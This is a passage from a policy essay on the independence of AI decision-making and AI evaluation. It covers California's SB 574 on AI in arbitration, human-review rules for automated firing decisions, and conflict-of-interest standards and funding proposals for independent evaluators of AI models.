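In January the Senate committee knew of no opposition. By July the AAA had registered as "oppose unless amended", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). In its letter, the AAA said parts of its own AI standards shared the bill's aims, but warned that the bill's safeguards could get in the way of innovation and responsible use of AI. The AAA had a direct interest in the outcome. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* said an earlier form of the bill would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable".

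It is unclear whether the enacted version does that. Analyzing the issues and drafting an award sound like parts of a decision, and the AAA calls the result a preliminary decision in its own rules. The AAA could reply that its human arbitrators decide every case themselves and use the draft only as an aid. That argument is slightly stronger because the legislature removed the ban on tasks that "could influence" decisions. But the Assembly committee's staff thought the bill's longer list mostly restated the ban on delegation, so removing parts of it may have changed nothing.

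The law forbids an arbitrator to delegate, but the vendor of a fully automated service such as Arbitrus.ai could argue that nobody has delegated anything if the contract names the software itself as the arbitrator. A court might answer that California's arbitration law assumes an arbitrator is a person. The new section on arbitrators sets no penalty, so a losing party would probably have to ask a court to cancel the award, and might not know that the arbitrator had used AI.

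The law may also conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts might strike down a complete ban on AI in arbitration on this ground unless the Supreme Court ruled that automation is prohibited. The Senate committee thought SB 574 was safe because it only guides how arbitrators use AI and does not affect which claims people can arbitrate. The parties to an AI arbitration agreement could argue that the federal act requires courts to enforce the procedure they chose.

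Horton has also argued that AI rulings fall outside the federal act, which would leave states free to ban them. That argument would help protect a ban on fully automated services more than it would SB 574, because SB 574 regulates human arbitrators and the federal act clearly covers their awards.

If the ban survives, it removes every advantage a deployer could gain from an AI judge in California arbitration. But customers would return to human arbitrators and their repeat-player problems, and would lose any savings from AI. The ban also doesn't cover a company that uses AI to decide customer complaints without calling the process arbitration.

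### What if the company also picks the human?

Human review does not make an AI judge independent if the reviewer depends on the same company. California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, shows how this can happen. It bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a human "corroborate" the result. The employer must also notify the employee and, on request, describe the data it used. Governor Newsom signed the ban into law (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

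A manager who works for the employer could presumably do the corroborating. This may catch obvious mistakes, such as an accusation against the wrong employee. It is less likely to help when the system is slightly too harsh and the manager's own boss wants the employee gone.

A reviewer who depends on the company could tilt the final decisions in its favor even if the AI judge is neutral. Suppose the judge makes 100 mistakes, 50 against the company and 50 against customers. The company's reviewer corrects 40 of the mistakes that hurt the company but only 20 of those that hurt customers. Review has cut the total from 100 to 40, but 30 of the remaining mistakes hurt customers and only 10 hurt the company. These figures are invented, but the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed how often human reviewers can miss or hide problems when the party under review chooses and pays them.

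The AAA's arrangement is better in this respect because neither party picks the human arbitrator. Whether the arbitrator provides an independent check depends on how often they change the AI's draft. The AAA could publish that rate without identifying any case. A stricter procedure would have the arbitrator decide a random sample of cases before seeing the draft. This would cost more, but it would show how often the arbitrator and the AI disagree and which party benefits.

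### Rules for people who evaluate AI models

The most developed rules on independence apply to organizations that evaluate AI developers' models. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organizations. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the group, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to Dave and colleagues, it covers access to the model, pay that depends on the result, and recusal, which means stepping aside because of a conflict of interest.

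The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, applies similar ideas to evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, the companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should control what they publish and refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. Companies should also admit several evaluation organizations and let them reveal where they disagree.

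The rule on rewards addresses the behavior effect directly, and it would be just as useful for AI judges, because the vendor is paid even though the software isn't. Medicare's WISeR program would break such a rule, because the companies that review treatments earn more when Medicare doesn't pay. A vendor that charges a flat fee would comply, but it could still lose the contract if its judge ruled against the deployer too often.

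That remaining incentive is also the main weakness in the rules for evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He also argues that its conflict checks miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times the evaluator's current salary during an evaluation.

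The Forum could fix some of these gaps by changing its rules, for example to require evaluators to disclose job offers or to wait before working for a company they have evaluated. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such waiting periods could make evaluators harder to recruit, and that excluding everyone with past ties to a leading developer would probably be impractical. Bak-Coleman traced some of these ties in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The head of one Forum member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties are a reason to look closely at an evaluator's findings, but they don't show that the findings are biased.

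It is also hard to tell whether evaluators follow the rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined twelve evaluation projects using public documents, but the contracts were not public, so it had to rely on outward signs of independence. Publishing the terms on payment, access and editorial control would be an easy improvement.

As long as developers decide whom to invite, evaluators will depend on them for future access, and no rule for evaluators can change that. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, outside evaluations usually happen because a company agrees to or pays for them, and some companies have allowed very little time for the work. Two proposals would change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have AI companies pay into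 a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start. This would weaken the link between a company's money and an evaluator's verdict, but the companies could still jointly influence the choice of evaluators if their own group ran the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

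Some evaluators already refuse developers' money. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditor AVERI accepts no cash from leading AI companies or their executives and took no compensation for auditing Google DeepMind. But an auditor that charges nothing still needs the developer to invite it. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028. If they can still choose the auditor, they will be in much the same position as Gujarat's factories before the trial.
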